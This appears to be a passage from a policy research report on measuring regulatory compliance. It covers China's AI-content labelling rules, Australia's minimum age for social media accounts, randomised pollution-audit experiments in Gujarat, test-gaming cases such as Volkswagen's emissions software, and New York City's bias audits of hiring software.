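Evidence on whether the rules serve their purpose is limited. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University told Xinhua that users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40% since the Measures took effect, and that hidden labels had helped investigators trace one piece of fake news in 12 hours instead of the usual 72. Xinhua does not explain how the team measured scepticism, and the tracing result comes from a single case. More scepticism is not necessarily good if people also begin to doubt genuine videos.

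The compulsory labelling step for short videos may outlast the campaign that produced it, because the CAC would see at once if a platform removed the step. Better human review is easier to abandon, because a platform can reassign its reviewers without visibly changing the app.

### How to measure labelling properly

None of these figures comes from repeating the same test on comparable posts, so they do not establish whether labelling has declined or improved since September 2025. Each of the four groups needs its own measurement because their duties differ.

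AI services are the easiest to test. Researchers could ask every major service for the same set of images, videos and texts each month, download the results and check both labels. They could also record whether paying and free users receive different files. To test app stores, they could sample the AI apps on sale and see how many pass the same test.

Platforms are harder to test because the tester needs to know where each post came from. Researchers could upload both AI-generated and human-made videos, then record which ones receive a label within a day. Without the human-made videos, a platform that labelled everything would get a perfect score. Posting undeclared AI videos would break the rules, so the researchers would need official permission.

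To measure how often users label AI-generated posts, researchers would have to randomly sample new posts each quarter and determine which were AI-generated, either by asking the people who posted them or by having several experts judge each one. If 5% of posts were AI-generated, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 500 of them, enough to estimate the share with a label to within about four percentage points, not counting errors in identifying AI content.

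Researchers probably can no longer measure early compliance from the platforms themselves. The CAC has told platforms to label older short videos, so a video from September 2025 may now have a label that its first viewers never saw. Dimova and colleagues could study old cookie banners because web archives had saved them, but a similar study of AI labels would need copies of posts saved at the time.

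### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes comparable duties. Providers of AI systems must mark generated content in a form that software can read, and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. Xiong notes that Article 50, unlike the Chinese rules, does not cover ordinary users or platforms that only distribute content. Xiong and OCPL both give August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to meet the marking requirement. A code of practice discusses error rates, false alarms and whether marks survive editing, but OCPL notes that it sets no numerical thresholds.

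These duties were at most four months old in December 2026, too new to show how compliance changes over time. European researchers could still collect an early baseline by testing AI services directly. How platforms use the marks will depend partly on their own policies. In May 2026, for example, YouTube began adding automatic detection to its existing requirement that creators disclose realistic AI content.

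## Australia's minimum age for social media accounts

Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The law depends partly on people who may want to get around it, as do China's labelling rules, which users can evade by not declaring AI content. Its early effects are unusually well measured because the regulator surveyed children shortly before the start date and again three months later.

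### What platforms must do

The regulator is Australia's eSafety Commissioner. Its March 2026 compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age*, lists ten platforms that eSafety considers covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. eSafety has no power to declare a platform covered, so each company must assess whether its own platform is, and a court would settle any dispute.

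The maximum penalty was initially A$49.5 million (about US$35 million). To show that a platform broke the law, eSafety has to prove that the company lacked appropriate systems, not just that some children still have accounts. A court decides what was reasonable. Under eSafety's guidance, platforms cannot rely only on the age a user types in. They should combine several checks, such as estimating age from a selfie, and ask for stronger proof when they have reason to doubt the result.

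Children and parents face no penalty, because the law places the whole duty on the companies, which control how people sign up. Punishing families could also discourage children from reporting abuse. Groups that eSafety consulted already feared that children would not seek help if they could lose their account by complaining, so eSafety does not tell platforms when a child who complains is under age.

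The law restricts accounts, not viewing. A 14-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in.

### Counts of closed accounts

Platforms closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. By early March 2026 they had blocked more than 310,000 others, including some that children had tried to open after the law took effect. The companies supplied these figures in reply to legally enforceable notices.

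The totals count accounts rather than children, and one child may have had accounts on five platforms but used only two. Where a single login opens several services, a company may also have counted a restriction on a service the child had never visited. eSafety warns against using the numbers to judge whether a platform complied.

By its own count, Meta had closed 504,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by January 2026 and 756,000 by the end of June, according to Reuters' *Meta says it has taken down 756,000 Australian teen accounts*. The total reached 1,536,000 by early December, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Closures therefore rose from roughly 40,000 a month in the first half of the year to about 150,000 a month in the second.

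Meta may have closed accounts faster in those later months because the government was raising the maximum fine and threatening to sue. But Meta had also improved its detection tools, and some closures may have involved children who had opened new accounts. About half of the accounts Meta closed in the first year were still open, or had not yet been created, at the end of June.

### Four surveys

eSafety polled parents in January and February 2026, then published the first results from a survey of children in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026). Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed a separate group of adolescents. Researchers at James Cook and Deakin universities surveyed 14- and 15-year-olds in July, as reported in Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban*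 (2026).

| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, January–February 2026 | 898 parents of children aged 8–15 | Whether the child had their own account before the law took effect, and whether they had one now | 49.7% before, 31.3% after |
| eSafety, November–December 2025 and March–April 2026 | 803 children aged 10–15, surveyed both times | Whether they had their "own profile or own account" on a restricted platform used in the past four weeks | 52.4% before, 42.1% after |
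| Same survey | Same children | Whether they had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account | 85.9% before, 81.5% after |
| Barnes and colleagues, before the law and about three months after | 408 adolescents aged 12–16 at the start date | How often they had used social media in the past seven days | Daily use at ages 14–15: 78% before, 69% after |
| James Cook and Deakin, reported by Xinhua, July 2026 | 136 teenagers aged 14–15 | Whether they had lost an account, and whether they had kept or created one since the law took effect | 57 lost one, 105 kept or created one |

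The apparent rebound in account ownership after the minimum age took effect, from 31% in January to 42% in March and 77% in July, comes from combining different surveys. The January survey asked parents about children as young as eight, and the July survey asked a small group of older teenagers.

Among children who said they had used social media, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23% to 33% after the law took effect, so the poll of parents probably overstates the fall in account ownership. The survey of children may overstate it too, because it was run for the regulator and some children may have hidden their accounts.

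Barnes and colleagues compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over 16 and found no significant difference in use. They designed the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Daily use fell by nine points among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose by nine among those over 16, which suggests the law may have had some effect. The researchers recruited partly through social media advertisements and earlier trials, so their participants may not be typical.

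### Closed accounts, kept accounts and use without one

News reports often run together three outcomes that eSafety's survey of children keeps apart.

Of the children who had an account before the law took effect, 35% said a platform had shut one down because of the law. Many of them had another account or opened a new one, so only about a quarter of the original account holders had no account three months later.

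Most children who had social media accounts before the law took effect kept at least one. Out of every 100 children surveyed, 52 had an account beforehand, and 37 of these still had one in March or April. Another five had a new account. New accounts matter for future compliance because platforms can largely finish closing old accounts, but younger children keep reaching the age at which they want to join.

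Losing an account rarely meant giving up social media. Thirteen of the 100 children went from having an account to having none, but ten of them still used a restricted platform. On TikTok, the share of children with an account fell from 28.2% to 21.7%, while the share using the app fell only from 35.8% to 34.6%, which was not a statistically significant change. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites later data that also show teenagers' TikTok use falling by one percentage point.

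More than 80% of under-16s still use these platforms, but the law allows much of that use, so the figure is not a rate of violation. The law may still have helped children who now browse without an account. In March 2026 the government tied the law more closely to features such as endless feeds and personalised recommendations, some of which work only when a user is logged in. One child told eSafety that viewing as a guest was "limited".

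### Notices, investigations and a delayed lawsuit

eSafety sent its first information notices the day after the law took effect and had issued 23 to the ten platforms by the end of March. It then announced that it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

Its March report describes several weaknesses without naming the companies responsible. At least one platform invited children who had given their true age to take an age check in case they had entered it wrongly. Estimates from selfies are least reliable close to the age limit, so many 14- and 15-year-olds could pass. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although good practice is to allow no more than five. Some would not act on a parent's report without proof of the parent's relationship to the child, such as a lawyer's letter.

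Platforms fixed some of these problems after eSafety raised them. Several platforms limited repeat attempts at age checks or made it easier to find the form for reporting a child's account. One had allowed users an average of 24 face scans a day before it changed its practice, according to FBC News, a Fijian broadcaster. But in March most platforms still did not check a new user's age at sign-up or soon afterwards, and some systems for spotting children by their behaviour took months to flag an account.

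eSafety had aimed to decide on enforcement in at least some of the five cases by the middle of 2026. In June the government instead proposed to double the maximum fine and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, reports. By October the maximum was A$109.2 million, and eSafety could also question current and former employees, according to ifeng Tech, a Chinese news site. Communications Minister Anika Wells said that month that she expected eSafety to take the five services to the Federal Court, but it had not yet filed a case.

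The delay is largely due to how the law defines a violation. To prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, eSafety needs to know which checks the company considered, what they would have cost and how well its existing checks worked. The company holds most of that evidence, so the new powers may matter more than the larger fine.

### The replies of the platforms and the government

Meta (2026) says it is meeting its obligations. It uses AI to look for clues to a user's age, such as birthday posts and mentions of school grades, and it has tried to stop children from registering again. It mainly complains that platforms check age inconsistently, and it wants app stores or phone operating systems to verify a user's age once and pass the result to every app.

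There is a good case for this, since users would find it harder to avoid a single check by moving to a laxer platform. But Apple already offered apps a signal of a user's age range, and eSafety complained in March that some companies that had called for app stores to do more had not adopted it. Meta began using the signal in Australia in November. The signal is of limited use for now because it depends on parents choosing to have a child's age confirmed when they set up the phone.

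Reddit and a rights group called the Digital Freedom Project have challenged the law in Australia's High Court. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, reports that both object to the law's effect on political communication, and that Reddit also denies that it belongs in the same category as the other platforms. The court heard the cases in early November.

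The government blames the companies. After the March report, a minister accused some of them of "taking the mickey" with lax checks, according to SBS's *Australia investigating tech giants over teen social media ban breaches*. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reports that the government compared the law to a minimum drinking age when eSafety's survey of children came out in July. Like a drinking age, a minimum age for social media can be worthwhile even if some teenagers evade it. But shops and bars are expected to ask for proof of age, and many children with social media accounts said nobody had asked them.

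### How much do workarounds matter?

The law seems to have achieved little partly because platforms had not checked children's ages, and not only because teenagers outwitted it. eSafety asked children who still had accounts why they did, and let them choose more than one reason. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% that their account listed them as 16 or older, and 18% that an age check had got their age wrong.

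More deliberate methods were less common. Twelve percent used tricks such as make-up or someone else's ID, 11% got help from a parent, 8.5% opened a new account after losing one and 7% used a VPN. Entering a false age also works, but only if the platform accepts a self-declared age, which is not enough under the guidance.

Barnes and colleagues found somewhat more checking. Two-thirds of the under-16s who used their own accounts had encountered an age check, though often the platform had only asked their age. Both results can be true, because a child with several accounts may face a check on one platform and not on another.

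These figures probably understate how much children could evade a stricter system. A child who isn't asked for proof of age has no reason to borrow an ID or install a VPN. As platforms check more accounts, the share held by children who were never checked should shrink, and more may belong to children who got past a check. A regulator may therefore gain most at first by making platforms perform basic checks, but later improvements will depend more on how well the checks resist evasion.

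Evasion also makes under-age accounts harder to detect. Parents are well placed to report them, but a child who hides an account from a platform may hide it from their parents too. That could explain why fewer parents knew about their children's social media use after the law took effect, though the survey had no questions about hiding accounts. Awareness fell only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12.

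### What the official evaluation can measure

eSafety's evaluation began with 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and a parent of each, surveyed in November and December 2025. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped to design it. A smaller group answered the three-month survey. Further rounds were scheduled for June and July 2026, the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. The repeated questions should show whether account ownership keeps falling, levels off or recovers.

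The evaluation will track whether children lose accounts or get around the restrictions, what else they do online, how their wellbeing and family life change, and whether social norms shift. Researchers will combine the surveys with interviews, administrative records and software that records what some participants do on their phones. The phone data should help correct for children who misreport their use.

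The share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, an early sign of a change in norms. If the decline continues, fewer children may want accounts, which would make the law easier to enforce.

eSafety's investigators, rather than the evaluation, assess whether platforms have complied. The law's effect will be hard to separate from other changes, because the law began across Australia on the same day and the children get older between surveys. The 16-year-olds in the sample provide a partial comparison. The baseline may also miss part of the change, because Meta began closing accounts before the law took effect, while the first survey was still under way.

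## Factory pollution: experiments on auditors and inspections

Australia's evaluators had no comparable group outside the law, but economists and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat could randomly assign factories to two audit systems. Their experiment is the strongest evidence on whether an audit's design changes what the auditor reports and how the audited firm responds.

A *third-party audit* is a compliance check by a body that is neither the regulator nor the regulated firm. *Audit design* covers who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see and test and how often, and who checks the auditor.

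### Plants that hired their own auditors

Gujarat's High Court introduced third-party environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, usually a private firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

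The court had foreseen some of the risks. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors caught filing false reports could lose their certificates. But the plant still chose the auditor and paid for the audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (US$480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and gave them only a cursory review.

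### Four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
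- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

### How the false reports came to light

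The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points in the plant and with the same methods. Late in the second year, they also visited plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles. The colleges found that only 41% were.

The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit. Of their particle readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the re-checks. Auditors had apparently invented readings that would pass without looking too good. If plants had instead been running their filters just hard enough to pass, the re-checks should have clustered in the same range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

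The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%, but some misreporting continued. For particles, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new rules, so the difference came from the incentives, not from more honest firms joining the new scheme.

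### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, a survey team measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the gap shrank to 0.11, which is barely statistically significant. They argue against using the cap because those plants had long records of violations.

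The compliance rate, meaning the share of readings within the limit, rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which could cut their pollution a great deal and still be over the limit.

Those plants reacted because of how the regulator punished violations. When its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when the reading was above ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore raised the expected penalty mainly for the worst polluters. The compliance rate alone would not have shown the main benefit of the reform.

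Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year under either system, so better auditors could not improve the reporting from those plants. There are signs that under the old rules the dirtiest plants were among them.

### Which change did the work?

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all the parts together. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and the parts probably depend on each other. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could keep the money and go on inventing numbers. If colleges re-checked the readings but plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. Assigning auditors at random would do little good if the fee were too low to pay for the samples.

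Two weaker pieces of evidence come from comparisons that were not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. Pollution reported under the new rules had been falling from season to season, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, with no such jump in the comparison group. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after one of their readings had recently been re-checked, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

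### Does the improvement last?

Two years is a short time to test a reform that depends on auditors and re-checkers staying independent of each other, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the two groups might eventually collude. Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. 3ie, which funded the evaluation, does not say whether the audit reports stayed accurate after that.

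India's national rules now use part of the design. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment of auditors but leaves their fees to later guidelines. An agency will monitor auditors' performance, but the clause assigning this task does not mention random re-checks. Another clause lists audits assigned by a project's own developer among the auditors' tasks, so it is unclear how many audits will be assigned at random. If the Gujarat changes work only together, adopting one of them may achieve little.

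Evidence from China suggests that outside assignment can fail when those being monitored can give their monitors other business. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) studies cities whose air-monitoring stations are run by contractors the cities did not choose. Measured air pollution drops around the time a city government signs a separate contract with one of these contractors. The reform that introduced this arrangement had no effect on these separate contracts where the city official was 58 or older, which suggests that career ambition is the motive. A regulator that assigns auditors would therefore also have to watch what else the audited firm buys from them.

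### Twice as many inspections

The same four economists also tested whether more government inspections would help. They worked with an Indian regulator to double the inspection rate in a randomly chosen group of plants, and also chose at random which plants got the extra visits (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly.

The extra, random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. Inspectors had concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten visits a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. The random visits mostly reached plants that inspectors had already judged less urgent. If those plants were violating the rules only mildly, the regulator was unlikely to punish them severely.

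Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of randomly assigned inspections. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it depends on their model of how regulators and plants behave. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

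This is consistent with the case for random re-checks, which were meant to catch false audit reports. Inspectors had some idea which plants were dirty, but nobody could tell from a neat audit report whether the auditor had made it up. A regulator with few inspectors could still inspect a small random sample of plants to estimate the compliance rate, and send its remaining inspectors where it expects serious violations.

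### Clean on the day of the test

In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls for the visit and switch them off afterwards. American air monitoring has a similar weakness, because some monitors run only once every six days, on a public schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data, which also cover the days in between, and found that the air near these monitors was significantly worse on days when they were off.

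This is persuasive because neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle. The gap was widest when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests to Zou that local governments helped coordinate the temporary cuts. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of mining and wood-product manufacturing, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

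Law in Action's *When the Cat’s Away the Mice Pollute* reports that the air was on average 1.6% cleaner on monitoring days. This small difference can matter for a county close to the limit, because exceeding it brings heavy penalties. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) has since evaluated monitoring schedules that leave gaps of three, six or twelve days. Its report calls the difference between monitored and unmonitored days the "pollution gap", according to Mitchell Williams' *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*.

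A local government might also switch a monitor off when it expects bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, devised a test for this that compares the timing of missing readings with the days when the same government had issued a pollution alert. Auditors of other industries could likewise treat missing records as possible evidence of concealment.

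Volkswagen used software to make its diesel cars comply with emission limits only during tests. American regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, on rollers, using a fixed pattern of speeds. The software recognised the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

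Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015 after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The first of these American cars were 2009 models, so a compliance curve based on the official test would have shown years of success. A city has to arrange its cleaner days repeatedly, but Volkswagen wrote its software once and copied it into every car. Testing more cars in the same laboratory would not have exposed the problem, which the researchers found by changing the test conditions.

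### One plant's fine and its neighbours

Shimshack and Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. Most of the effect came from the other mills, which had learned that their regulator was willing to impose fines. Warning letters and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

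French websites seem to have reacted in the same way when the CNIL fined Google and Facebook. The paper-mill study is stronger evidence because it covers many fines in many states, though regulators did not choose whom to fine at random. Its data on violations also come from the mills' own discharge reports. A fine might have made some mills report less honestly instead of polluting less, although knowingly filing a false report is a crime.

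If one fine deters a whole industry in a state, dividing the number of fines by the number of firms is a poor measure of how likely firms think they are to be fined. Each firm may raise its estimate whenever a neighbour pays a fine.

### Harrington's puzzle

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the American economist Winston Harrington noted that regulators rarely inspected polluters and seldom fined the violators they found, yet most firms seemed to comply most of the time. The simple expected-penalty model predicts widespread violation under these conditions.

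Harrington answered that regulators can treat firms differently according to their records. Suppose that compliance costs a plant €100,000 a year and the largest possible fine is €80,000. Inspectors visit ordinary plants once every five years on average and put any violators they find on a watchlist without fining them. They visit listed plants every year and fine any that are still violating. Each year, half of the listed plants that comply return to the ordinary group.

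A plant that always violates soon ends up on the list permanently and pays €80,000 a year. A plant that violates in the ordinary group but complies on the list spends about 29% of its time on the list, at an average cost of about €29,000 a year. The second strategy is much cheaper, so the plant complies 29% of the time, even though compliance costs more than the fine and the regulator never collects a fine. If inspectors visited ordinary plants every other year and released only a fifth of compliant plants from the list each year, the plant would comply 71% of the time, at an average cost of about €71,000 a year.

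The EPA uses a system like this. According to the economist Gautam Gowrisankaran, it designates repeat offenders as high-priority violators, who then face more scrutiny and larger penalties. But a watchlist works only if the regulator can tell who is violating the rules and plants expect it to keep track of their past violations.

The puzzle may also be smaller than it looks. Nyborg and Telle (2006) examined Norwegian enforcement records and found that minor violations were common and brought little punishment. Serious violations were rarer, and firms that committed them faced credible threats of harsh penalties. This is roughly what the ordinary model predicts. The Gujarat findings also suggest that some compliance may exist only on paper where firms or their own auditors supply the data.

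### From smokestacks to software

These studies support several features of audit design, with different degrees of confidence.

| Feature | Evidence for it | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body assigns the auditor and pays a fixed, adequate fee | False reports fell by about 80% in Gujarat | The experiment tested it only as part of a package |
| Independent experts re-check a random share of the auditor's work | Same experiment | Same weakness |
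| Auditors earn more for accuracy | Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began | No random comparison |
| Tests come without warning and under ordinary conditions | Zou's pollution gap; Volkswagen | Both cases show the harm of predictable tests, not the size of the benefit from changing them |
| Inspectors choose where to look for serious violations | Random extra inspections achieved little | The threefold advantage comes from a simulation |
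| Bad results lead to penalties | The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution most | Regulators did not vary the penalties at random |

Auditors under technology rules can face the same conflict of interest. New York employers choose and pay the firms that carry out their bias audits, and large platforms in the EU do the same for their yearly audits. The remedy is harder to apply here. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms and hundreds of similar plants, so almost any auditor could take any plant. If only a few firms understand a complicated product, a randomly assigned auditor may spend most of the year learning how it works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

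The Gujarat audits also measured pollution against a legal limit in an agreed unit, so two competent teams sampling the same pipe should get similar results. But if auditors are asked whether a recommendation system harms teenagers, even competent teams may disagree because they chose different tests. A bonus for matching a second team's findings would then reward auditors for thinking alike. Paying auditors for accuracy makes sense only for the parts of a software audit that have a right answer, such as whether a site stops sending data after a user opts out.

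Smoke disperses, but a company can save the exact version of a program that the auditor examined, along with its settings and test data, so a second team can repeat the test months later. Re-checks could then be cheaper and more precise than they were in Gujarat. They would still miss a program that behaves differently when it detects a test, so some checks would have to use the product as ordinary customers receive it.

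## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Employers in New York City that rely heavily on software to decide whom to hire must have an outside auditor check it for bias every year. The employers choose and pay the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The city's Local Law 144, passed in late 2021, was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial software. The agency responsible for the law, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), postponed the start date twice while it wrote the detailed rules. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

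### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. Under DCWP's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other evidence, such as a recruiter's judgement. So two employers can use the same product, but only one may have to audit it. *Null Compliance* points out that the only difference may be how each employer describes its hiring process.

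An employer that uses a covered tool has three duties:

- An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, although a change to the software can make the results out of date sooner.
- The employer must post a summary of the results in a clear and conspicuous place on the jobs section of its website.
- It must tell applicants that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. They may ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it.

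Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year would cost an employer $547,500 at the top rate. The law doesn't specify whether an employer commits one violation per tool, per job posting or per applicant, so the maximum total penalty is unclear.

All these duties fall on the employer, even though most employers lease their software from a vendor. The vendor usually holds the model and the training data, which neither the employer nor its auditor can normally inspect. The city regulates employers within its borders but has little power over software companies elsewhere.

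### Working out an impact ratio

The main number in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Audits must report these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

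The 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. Federal agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The EEOC calls this a rule of thumb, and a low ratio does not prove illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.3 has still complied with that law, though it may be breaking others.

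Missing data can easily change an audit's result. Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.84. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and two of them advanced. If all 20 were women, the ratio would be 0.73, and if all were men, 0.97. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audited tools could fall below four-fifths, depending on the demographics of the applicants with missing data.

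The required measure can also miss disparities in who gets an interview. For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above it, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the required measures for this kind of mismatch with how employers use the tools.

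Pooling data can also hide differences. If a tool selects women twice as often as men for one job and men twice as often as women for another, the combined figures may show no difference. Gerchick and colleagues found that some audits lacked an explanation of how the data had been combined, and that some made questionable use of test data instead of real hiring records.

### What 155 student investigators found

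For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, so those that posted nothing had not necessarily broken it.

*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for a missing document, only some of which would mean that the employer broke the law. An employer that uses no such software has nothing to post, and one that emails its notices has met its duty to give notice, though the students could not see the emails. An employer that uses covered software is breaking the law if its audit is missing because it has never heard of the rule, is still looking for an auditor, or is keeping a finished audit private. Another may have posted its audit where applicants are unlikely to find it. Others have decided, some of them probably correctly, that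 the law does not cover their software.

The law does not give the public enough information to tell these cases apart. The city keeps no register of audits, and employers do not have to explain why they have not posted one.

### Finding and keeping the audits

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the work, searching careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies. When they found a report on an auditor's website, they looked there for others. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, some of them on the websites of vendors or auditors rather than employers.

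They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% use software to track job applications, according to an industry report. That gap exaggerates the problem, because the software may only store applications or schedule interviews, and a company may not use it to make decisions about jobs in New York. Even so, 2% is low enough to suggest that many large employers either consider themselves exempt or do not comply.

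One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they left it out. More often, employers or auditors posted the second year's audit at the same web address as the first, erasing the earlier results. The researchers began saving permanent copies when they noticed this.

The replacements are evidence that some employers renewed their audits, but they also make any decline harder to measure, because a later visitor can't tell whether an employer has posted an audit every year or has just posted its first. *Null Compliance* found 13 distinct reports by the law's fifth month, and Gerchick and colleagues found 44 by its sixteenth. The second team searched for much longer and didn't limit itself to a fixed list of employers, so the increase doesn't show that compliance tripled.

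Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive, a standard format and a duty to preserve old audits. An archive would show researchers which employers stopped posting audits, but not which employers should have posted them. The copies Gerchick and colleagues saved may be the best available starting point for the first two years, since their dataset records the employer, the auditor and the year.

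### The Comptroller's audit

New York State's Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement system ineffective in a December 2025 report. DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

The complaints process was partly to blame. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information and complaints line, posing as people with a problem about a hiring tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells advice on these audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain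 to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

DCWP also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. These violations are not confirmed, and one company may account for several, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

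DCWP chose its 32 companies from lists of employers that had already posted audits, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. However thorough, a review of those companies would have missed every employer that had posted nothing. Publishing an audit also made an employer more likely to be reviewed.

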